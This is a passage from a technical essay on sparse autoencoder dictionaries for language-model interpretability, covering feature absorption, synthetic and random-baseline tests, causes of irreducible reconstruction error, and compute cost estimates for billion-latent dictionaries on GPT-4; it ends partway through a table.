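A latent may also appear to represent a concept while missing many of its occurrences. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They looked for latents that track a word's first letter, which is always known. One latent activated on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from this latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

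They call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%. Because "short" always starts with S, the combined latent never indicates an S that isn't there. The general "starts with S" latent then doesn't fire on "short", even though it fires on other words that start with S.

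Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only with another, the latent for the more general concept was inactive whenever the more specific concept was present.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes its place. Anthropic's study suggests that a wider dictionary has latents for more concepts, but each specific latent it adds could also cause a general latent to miss cases. For example, a wide dictionary's latent for deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own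 latents.

First letters may be an extreme case, because every word is an example of some letter. Changes to training may also help. A Matryoshka dictionary is trained to reconstruct each activation both with all its latents and with only the first few, such as the first 128. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) explains that this encourages the dictionary to put common, general concepts in its early latents. Training then benefits less from leaving a general concept to later, specific latents.

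### Tests where the true concepts are known

Nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts, so researchers also test dictionaries on artificial activations built from concepts they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 concepts random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, also with about 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible.

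They compared TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with two other common designs. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of samples, and JumpReLU learns a cutoff for each latent. The table shows the share of concepts that had a closely matching latent.

| Design | All concepts equally common | Frequencies vary widely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

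A dictionary can have a fairly low error without having found the concepts that produced the data. Despite their poor results, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance when frequencies varied. When frequencies were equal, BatchTopK explained about 67%, yet only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The low percentages are less concerning if we count occurrences of concepts rather than distinct concepts. In the test with varied frequencies, the most common concept appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000, and the dictionaries mostly found the common ones. If they had found exactly the most common concepts, 7–9% of concepts would account for about 50–59% of occurrences, and the 43% that TopK found would account for almost 99%. Anthropic's frequency rule, applied to 3,200 latents, predicts that about 54% of the concepts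 have a latent. TopK's 43% is reasonably close to this, but the other designs found far fewer.

The test also has many concepts for its number of dimensions. According to the classical result on recovering mixtures, the number of dimensions must exceed a constant multiple of 20·ln(3,200/20), where the logarithmic expression is about 101 before multiplying by the constant. With only 100 dimensions, the test is near the point where even someone who knew all the directions might struggle to tell which concepts were active. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their setup is easier than reality in another respect, because their concepts occur independently, while those in a real model are correlated.

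The SynthSAEBench test is less crowded and has a more realistic structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, making some correlated and others hierarchical, so that a specific concept could occur only with its general parent. They estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion concepts would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They used only 4,096 latents, reasoning that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are concepts.

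Each latent was scored on how well its activity matched that of its closest concept, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best dictionaries averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the dictionaries failed to extract some of the available information. The 0.88 is much better than 7–9%, but it measures the quality of the latents rather than how many concepts they cover, and 4,096 latents could match at most a quarter of the concepts.

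Matryoshka dictionaries had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own dictionaries on the same benchmark, Matryoshka matched the true concepts worst and TopK best. This suggests that how well a dictionary recovers concepts depends heavily on its training settings, and that none of these percentages should be applied directly to a frontier model.

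### Random baselines

On real activations, researchers can test only indirectly whether latents are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether dictionaries could pass these tests without learning properly. They trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions that kept part of the dictionary at or near random values. A frozen decoder has random latent directions that never change. A frozen encoder has random weights for detecting when each latent should be active, and training can adjust only its cutoffs. A soft-frozen decoder has directions that can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

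The next table gives average results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent can identify a property of a text, such as its language or topic, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
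| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on how well a language model could explain its latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found real concepts.

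However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any concept perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but a partial match may be enough to pass the tests. Their stricter version, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, allows a match of about 0.31 and still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing.

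A dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can learn when each latent should be active even though the latent's direction is random. Freezing the encoder is the harder test for explanations, and the gap was much larger in that case. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents had an explanation score above 0.7.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin repeated the standard tests on the same dictionary with different random seeds. On the one-latent probing test, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between the fully trained version and the frozen decoder. This supports the complaint that the tests are weak, but it also makes a near tie weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good. Across all their models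 and designs, Korznikov and colleagues found that full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

They also considered the objection that a dictionary may represent a concept with a group of latents. When they let the probes use five latents, full training beat the best random version by 3–8%. This advantage is modest, and five latents are few compared with the 160 active on each token.

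Heap and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on language models with random weights and still found latents that people could interpret, even though the models had learned nothing. This is probably because a random network still passes along information about the words in its input, so a latent can respond to a particular word even if the model hasn't learned anything about what it means. An accurate explanation of when a latent is active therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the corresponding concept.

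Interventions on a trained model give better evidence that it uses a latent as a concept. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. But they tested only a small selection of latents this way. Their completeness study relied on written explanations alone, so the frequency rule predicts when a dictionary will have a latent with the right label, but not whether the model uses that latent as a concept.

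## Theory and measurement of the error that remains

The forecasts for GPT-4 depend heavily on the floor, and the counts of concepts are based on the assumption that additional latents will keep capturing new ones. Both depend on what causes the remaining error. If it comes from rare concepts, a wider dictionary should capture them. If it comes from noise, feature manifolds or flaws in training, adding latents might reduce the error very slowly, or reduce it without capturing many new concepts.

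### Noise and the unexpected floor

Gao and colleagues initially expected the error to have no floor, because a dictionary with unlimited latents could copy its input perfectly. A language model's loss does have one, because text is partly unpredictable.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix more and less structured components, and that the less structured ones have smaller width exponents. To test the extreme case, pure noise, they trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on random vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for the real activations. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents.

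Error from this kind of noise would keep falling as dictionaries get wider, but so slowly that it would look like a floor over any range of widths that researchers can test. Suppose the 0.199 floor in the GPT-4 law at k = 32 is really error from noise, and that this error is 0.199 at 100,000 latents. With an exponent of 0.04, it would fall to about 0.138 at a billion latents and 0.105 at a trillion. GPT-4's activations presumably have more than 768 dimensions, which should make the decline slower. The experiment shows that noise could bend the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain much noise.

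### A problem with measuring the error

A single error figure can hide poor reconstruction. Many language models produce a few extremely large activations, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest badly. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

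At the same sparsity, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the error in the rest of the activation by up to 33.9% and the damage to the subject model by up to 44%. So in models with such a direction, some of the remaining error arises because the dictionary uses latents to represent it, which is unnecessary.

The same direction also made dictionaries look less consistent than they were. Of the 50 most important latents in one training run, 47 on average had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the affected models, the fix raised the share of the top 50 that appeared in both runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This could explain some of the disagreement between runs that Paulo and Belrose reported.

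This problem affects the GPT-4 law less because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training. But floors from studies that scale activations differently cannot be compared directly.

### How a dictionary divides its latents among concepts

Michaud and colleagues studied what happens when some concepts can be represented by more than one latent. They adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed for neural networks in general. For simplicity, they assume that each latent represents only one concept, which absorption violates, and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, which superposition violates.

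Under these assumptions the errors for different concepts simply add up:

Total loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common concept, nᵢ is the number of latents the dictionary uses for it, and L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains each time the concept appears. Training then amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents, n, among the concepts to minimize the total loss.

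If every concept is a single direction, the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the n most common concepts, as before. If a concept is a manifold, such as a circle, each extra latent lowers the loss on it a little further. Suppose that the loss on every concept i falls as nᵢ^(−β), where nᵢ is the number of latents given to that concept, and that frequencies again fall as i^(−(1+α)).

One more latent on concept i then lowers the total loss by about β·pᵢ·nᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best division, this gain must be the same for every concept, because otherwise moving a latent from one concept to another would reduce the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives:

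nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The shares shrink as concepts get rarer, until some concept, number c on the list, gets only about one latent. The dictionary finds the c most common concepts and misses the rest. The share of concept i is therefore about (c/i)^γ, and adding up the shares gives the width:

n ≈ c^γ·(1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … + 1/c^γ)

What happens next depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

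- If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing with c. The width is then proportional to c, so doubling the number of latents doubles the number of concepts found. The loss falls as n^(−α), as it does when every concept is a single direction.
- If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The most common concepts keep a fixed share of all latents however wide the dictionary gets. The number of concepts found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as n^(−β).

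The next table applies these formulas with α = 0.5. The two values of β are illustrations.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts found with 16.8 million latents | 4.3 million | 54,000 |
| Concepts found with a billion latents | 250 million | 940,000 |
| Latents spent on the most common concept, out of a billion | 0.2% | 34% |

With β = 0.05, a dictionary 60 times wider learns only 17 times as many concepts, and a dictionary with a billion latents learns fewer than a million concepts.

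A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common concept is a manifold and every other concept needs exactly one latent. With α = 0.5 and β much smaller, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, so about 97% of its latents went to the manifold. Setting β to 0.05 reproduces their result, and by the same calculation a dictionary of a billion latents would find about 15 million concepts.

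Noise would also draw latents away from rare concepts, because in this model it is present on every token and its loss falls very slowly as latents are added.

### Whether manifolds absorb latents in practice

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds. When the manifold was the surface of a sphere, adding latents kept reducing the loss. For higher-dimensional spheres, the loss did not level off until the dictionary had at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions.

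When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a latent activates when its score passes a threshold. On a sphere's surface, only points near the latent's direction can pass, but when the distance varies, a point far from the centre can pass even if it lies in a different direction. This makes it hard for a latent to respond only to a small patch. Both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries behaved this way.

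Real concepts seem to vary in strength, since a text can be slightly or very much about something. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime, but they consider the question unresolved because nobody knows the shapes of real feature manifolds or the true frequencies of concepts.

Their estimates of α have weaker support. One method estimates α from the exponents of scaling laws for language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34. This relies on the speculative assumption that the exponents reflect how quickly concepts get rarer. These values are above 0.05, so dictionaries would be in the harmful regime if real manifolds were like the surface of a sphere.

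The other method uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two of these dictionaries by how often they activate and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the power is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative, which points to the harmless regime. In any case, the frequencies of latents may differ from those of concepts because of splitting and absorption.

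Under Anthropic's frequency rule, a dictionary with ten times as many alive latents can find concepts ten times as rare. Both regimes can produce this rule, so it doesn't show which one holds. In the harmless regime, the frequency of the rarest concept found falls as n^(−(1+α)), which matches the rule if α is close to zero, as in Zipf's law. In the harmful regime, it falls as n^(−(1+β)), which matches if β is close to zero. Reaching a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion latents in both cases, but in the harmful regime most of those latents would be dividing up common concepts.

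A more direct check is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as they would if many of them covered one small manifold. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. An image-recognition model had many more close pairs, although some could be duplicates.

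This makes a huge build-up of latents on a simple curve unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a build-up on larger manifolds. On a sphere in seven dimensions, even 10,000 evenly spread latents would have a similarity of only about 0.9 to their nearest neighbours.

Newer evidence suggests that real dictionaries do use extra latents to represent manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for age, temperature, colour and days of the week in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

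A dictionary can represent such a curve with a small fixed group of latents that together span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries do some of both, a mixture they call dilution. In tests on artificial manifolds, compact groups appeared when about four latents were active at once. With fewer active, the dictionary broke the manifolds into unrelated pieces, and with more, many redundant latents activated for each point.

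They also prove that a dictionary with low error will use a compact group if its latents are different enough from each other. For a circle, which spans two dimensions, the condition is that every pair of latents has a cosine similarity below one-third. Wide dictionaries are unlikely to meet this condition, since splitting produces many closely related latents.

Dilution makes the optimistic result obtained with varying strength less reassuring. However, Bhalla and colleagues did not measure the share of all latents that goes to manifolds, which is what matters for a billion-latent dictionary.

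### Separating the error into two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation, then tried to predict this error just by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix. They used Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

A fixed matrix should predict the error from a missing concept well. That error equals the concept's strength times its direction, and if the direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, a matrix can compute the error directly from the activation. Mistakes such as activating the wrong latent depend on the activation in more complicated ways, so a matrix can't predict them well.

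The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. The predictable share of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries, as we would expect if they were missing fewer concepts.

By contrast, the unpredictable part of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider at the same sparsity in the middle layers of both Gemma models. If this continued, even a billion latents would not reduce it. Nonlinear error fell somewhat with width at other layers, although few dictionaries were available there. It also fell when more latents were active.

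The total error in their fit levelled off above the nonlinear part. Some linearly predictable error would therefore also remain at any width, which suggests that the activations contain something that is not a sparse set of concepts. Engels and colleagues divide the error into three pieces:

- absent concepts, which have no latent yet;
- a dense component, which might be noise or a more complex structure;
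- introduced error, which comes from the dictionary's own mistakes on concepts it does have.

They suggest that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. To test the method, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations, because every concept in a reconstruction is known. They then hid some latents and added noise to either the input or the output. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

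However, the method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions. Even without noise, the estimated nonlinear error changed as more concepts were hidden, when it should have stayed constant. The method therefore depends on how concepts are arranged in the activation space, and a constant estimate of nonlinear error does not prove that the amount of introduced error is constant.

Other tests found modest differences between the two parts. Engels and colleagues took the error from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. It still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, which suggests that this part isn't pure noise.

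Researchers also can't dismiss the remaining error as harmless, because when Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, the subject model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Replacing the encoder with a slower search for which latents to activate on each token, while keeping the latents' directions fixed, lowered the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. If that part is introduced error, it must come mainly from the learned directions or the sparse design itself, rather than from a poor choice of active latents.

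They also found that wide and narrow dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. They attribute this to the dense component and introduced error, which already make up most of the total error beyond about 16,000 latents and hardly change with width. If they are right, making dictionaries wider would do little to reduce the error at Gemma's middle layers, though the widest dictionaries in the collection have only about a million latents.

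### Fitting every layer of two models

The nonlinear part of the error and the scaling curve both vary by layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. They then tried to predict each layer's width exponent from the shape of its activations.

They focused on intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood. Curvature is the extent to which activations depart from a flat surface. They measured it by comparing each point's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. They treated all the activations at a layer as a single manifold, whereas Michaud and colleagues treat each concept as a separate manifold.

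The main limitation is that most layers share only two dictionary widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 in the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger. Two widths are not enough to distinguish a small exponent from a high floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted every layer with a law that has no floor. With 50 active latents, curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger.

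Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a fit this good could just reflect a smooth trend with depth. To test this, each model's layers were divided into four consecutive blocks, and each block was predicted from the other three, leaving out the layers next to the block being predicted. The table shows the resulting R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average.

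| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth (cubic curve) | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A relationship fitted on one model also predicted the other, with an R² of at least 0.92. This is good evidence that the shape of the activations contains useful information about scaling. The test somewhat disadvantages depth as a predictor, because a curve in depth must extrapolate to layers outside the fit, while the geometric measurements come from the held-out layers. After removing a flexible depth trend, Zaher and colleagues could not predict the small remaining variation from geometry. Both models also belong to the same family.

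The cause of the correlation is less clear. A layer might have a high intrinsic dimension simply because more concepts are active on each token. The result would then fit the rare-concept explanation as well as one based on curved surfaces.

### The evidence on floors at six layers

Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model, where Gemma Scope includes up to seven widths. In both models, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature had higher floors. With three layers per model, chance would produce this order in both about one time in 36, so the evidence is only suggestive.

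At the three layers of the smaller model, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Curvature therefore seems to be related mainly to the height of the floor, and to the no-floor exponent only because that exponent depends on the floor's height.

These exponents are also about twice GPT-4's 0.181 at the same sparsity. With an exponent of 0.39, halving the removable error takes only about six times as many latents. If that held for a frontier model, a billion latents would remove nearly all the removable error, and almost all the remaining error would be the floor.

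But the widest dictionaries, which matter most for estimating a floor, are the least well trained. Google used 4 billion tokens to train dictionaries of up to about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with a million. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens GPT-4 dictionaries need to converge grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. On that basis, Zaher and colleagues estimate that the million-latent dictionaries needed about 60 billion tokens, nearly four times the number used. Undertraining the widest dictionaries would flatten the curve, which could be mistaken for a floor.

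They partly dealt with this by dropping measurements that no law of this form could fit, such as cases where the error rose with width. This removed 9% of the data, mostly at the two largest widths. The remaining wide dictionaries could still be undertrained, so these floors may be too high.

To separate dimension from curvature without this problem, they built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and trained dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents on each, using the same stopping rule throughout. Across the 113 curved manifolds they analysed, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. Dictionaries reconstructed the 13 flat manifolds almost perfectly.

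The proposed mechanism is that a few active latents span a flat space, while a curved surface bends away from it. Covering the bends in a surface of dimension d can take up to d + d(d+1)/2 active latents. The six Gemma layers have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26, so the upper limit would be between 135 and 377, well above the 50 active latents in the main fits.

This mechanism explains why the error falls slowly better than it explains why the error would stop falling. With m latents spaced evenly around a circle and one active at a time, the average error is about π²/(3m²), or 0.6% for 24 latents and a hundredth of that for 240. Adding latents reduces the error because the circle curves less between neighboring latents. On a d-dimensional surface, the error falls roughly as m^(−2/d), so with 20 dimensions and one active latent, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many latents.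 Zaher and colleagues likewise conclude only that increasing width reduces this error slowly over the range that researchers can train, and leave open whether the error would remain at infinite width.

### What each explanation predicts for a billion latents

The explanations are hard to tell apart by error alone. If GPT-4's floor at k = 32 were real, the error at a billion latents would be 0.25. The next table gives rough estimates for the alternatives. The estimate for rare concepts uses the law without a floor. The estimates for manifolds and noise start from an error of 0.199 at 100,000 latents and assume it falls as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of 0.05 for manifolds and 0.04 for noise.

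| Source of the remaining error | Error at a billion latents | What the added latents would find | Test that would separate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare concepts | 0.18 | Mostly new, rarer concepts | Train at the same width on text where those concepts are common |
| Manifolds | 0.18 | Mostly finer divisions of common concepts | Group related latents and check whether the number of groups still grows |
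| Noise | 0.19 | Patterns with no clear meaning that differ between runs | Compare the added latents across runs |
| Poor training | Below 0.25, by an unknown amount | Depends on the training method | Improve training without adding latents |

Researchers have run partial versions of several of these tests. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than the matching Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity tested, and recovered more of the subject model's loss. If all the remaining error came from noise or curvature in the activations, changing the training text should not have helped this much. The result fits the rare-concept explanation well, although other differences in training could also have contributed.

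Bhalla and colleagues developed a way to find manifolds by grouping latents that activate together unusually often or unusually rarely. On artificial data, it recovered the correct manifolds without labels. Applying it to dictionaries of increasing width would show how fast the number of groups grows relative to the number of latents, which the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts.

The comparison across runs is harder to interpret because both noise and manifolds would make dictionaries disagree. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve, so researchers would need to compare whole groups of latents between runs. Groups that covered the same curve would match even if their individual latents did not, whereas latents fitted to noise would have nothing in common.

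There is strong evidence that training causes some of the error. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data for which a perfect solution existed, and the dictionaries mostly fell well short of it. Longer training might not fix this. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the best solution to a simplified version of the training problem and finds that this solution shrinks concepts that overlap heavily with others, sometimes to nothing. Even a common concept could be lost this way, and adding latents might not recover it.

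These causes probably act together, in proportions that vary by layer and model. Current evidence suggests that the GPT-4 floor is error that falls very slowly as width increases, rather than a permanent limit. Rare concepts and poor training have the most direct support as causes, and pure noise has the least. The largest unknown in counting concepts is the share of latents that manifolds absorb. Depending on that share, a billion latents could capture hundreds of millions of concepts or only a few million.

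The most useful experiment would train dictionaries to convergence at one layer, over at least a thousandfold range of widths, and measure both the error and the number of known concepts found at each width. This would take a lot of compute even well below a billion latents, since OpenAI did not have enough compute to finish training its 16-million-latent dictionary.

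## The cost of real training runs and of a complete dictionary

The compute needed to train a dictionary depends mostly on its width n, the length d of each activation, and the number of training tokens T. Given these numbers for GPT-4, a large AI company could train a dictionary with a billion latents at one layer, but a trillion latents would take far more compute than it could supply.

### The cost of one dictionary

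A dictionary with n latents has about 2dn parameters, because the encoder and decoder each have d weights per latent, where d is the width of the model's activations. A layer of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has about 12d² parameters. If d is 12,288, as in GPT-3, a billion-latent dictionary has over 13,000 times as many parameters as the layer it is meant to explain.

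*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists six main computations in each training step. Two run the encoder and decoder, and four calculate how to adjust the weights. Done in full, each takes about 2 × nd operations per token (one multiplication and one addition for each of nd weights), so training on T tokens takes about 12ndT operations.

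Most of this work involves latents that are inactive on the token. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip these latents in five of the six computations. The encoder's first step still has to score every latent to find the k highest. That leaves about 2ndT, as little as a sixth of the original compute.

Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries offer a check on the dense formula, 12ndT. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists the widths, locations and training lengths of more than 400 dictionaries, each trained at about five levels of sparsity. For the whole list, the formula gives about 6 × 10²² operations. The paper reports using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and 20% is about 6.3 × 10²² operations, so the formula's estimate is very close.

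### How much text a wider dictionary needs

Under OpenAI's n^0.65 rule, a dictionary ten times wider needs about 4.5 times as much text to converge. Gao and colleagues say the rule must stop holding at some point, because otherwise each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, text has to grow in proportion to width, so a dictionary ten times wider would need ten times as much.

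Anthropic's frequency rule roughly indicates where the slower growth might fail. The rarest concept a dictionary finds appears about once in n tokens, so the training text contains about T/n examples of it. The next table starts from OpenAI's largest run and ignores dead latents.

| Latents | Text, growing as n^0.65 | Examples of the rarest concept | Text, growing as n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
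| 16.8 million | 40 billion tokens | 2,400 | 40 billion tokens |
| 1 billion | 570 billion tokens | 570 | 2.4 trillion tokens |
| 1 trillion | 51 trillion tokens | 51 | 2,400 trillion tokens |

It isn't clear how many examples a latent needs. A few hundred seems plausible, but 51 seems low for learning a direction in thousands of dimensions. If training data grows in proportion to the number of latents, the number of examples per latent stays at 2,400, but a trillion latents would then need about eight times all the public text that people have written. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of such text.

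The subject model is similarly limited by its own training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a concept that appears once in a trillion tokens would have appeared about 15 times. A model may not learn many concepts from so few examples, so a dictionary may not need a trillion latents just to represent rare ones.

### A billion latents for GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's activation size, so this example uses GPT-3's, which is 12,288. The 16.8-million-latent dictionary then has 2 × 16.8 million × 12,288 parameters, or about 412 billion. Training it on 40 billion tokens took roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations if the sparse kernels gave their full saving, and up to 9.9 × 10²² if they gave none.

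A billion latents is 60 times as many, and with 14 times as much text, the compute rises by a factor of about 850. In the next table, the lower figure in each range assumes compute of 2ndT and the higher one 12ndT.

| Latents at one layer | Parameters | Operations, text growing as n^0.65 | Operations, text growing as n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16.8 million | 0.4 trillion | 1.6–9.9 × 10²² | 1.6–9.9 × 10²² |
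| 1 billion | 25 trillion | 1.4–8.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.9–35 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 trillion | 25,000 trillion | 1.2–7.5 × 10³⁰ | 5.9–35 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a dictionary of a billion latents at one layer would therefore take between 0.7 and 4 times as much compute as training GPT-4, or 3 to 17 times as much if the training text grows in proportion to the dictionary's width.

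If GPT-4 has about 100 layers (GPT-3 has 96), training a billion latents at every layer would take 1.4–8.4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 67 to 400 times GPT-4's training compute. This estimate supports Templeton and colleagues' 2024 prediction that finding every concept in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

Training runs have also grown since GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025, and has found that the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Training a billion latents at one layer of GPT-4 would take 1–4% as much compute as a 2026 run of that size, and training a billion at every layer would take 0.7 to 4 times as much as that run. But a 2026 model would probably need a wider dictionary than GPT-4, because larger subject models need more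 latents to reach the same error.

Suppose an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Lieberum and colleagues reached about half of peak on Google's own chips. If the training text grows as n^0.65, a billion latents at one layer would cost $16 million to $93 million. Doing the same at all 100 layers would cost $1.6 billion to $9.3 billion, and a trillion latents at a single layer would cost $1.4 trillion to $8.3 trillion.

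Using the dictionary also takes a lot of compute, because the encoder scores every latent on every token. With 16.8 million latents, this takes slightly more compute per token than running GPT-3, and with a billion it takes about 70 times as much as GPT-3. A company could not afford to run a dictionary that large on all of its traffic unless it found a way to skip most of the scoring.

### Which assumption matters most

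The next table starts from the lowest estimate for a billion latents at one layer, 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on compute |
| --- | --- |
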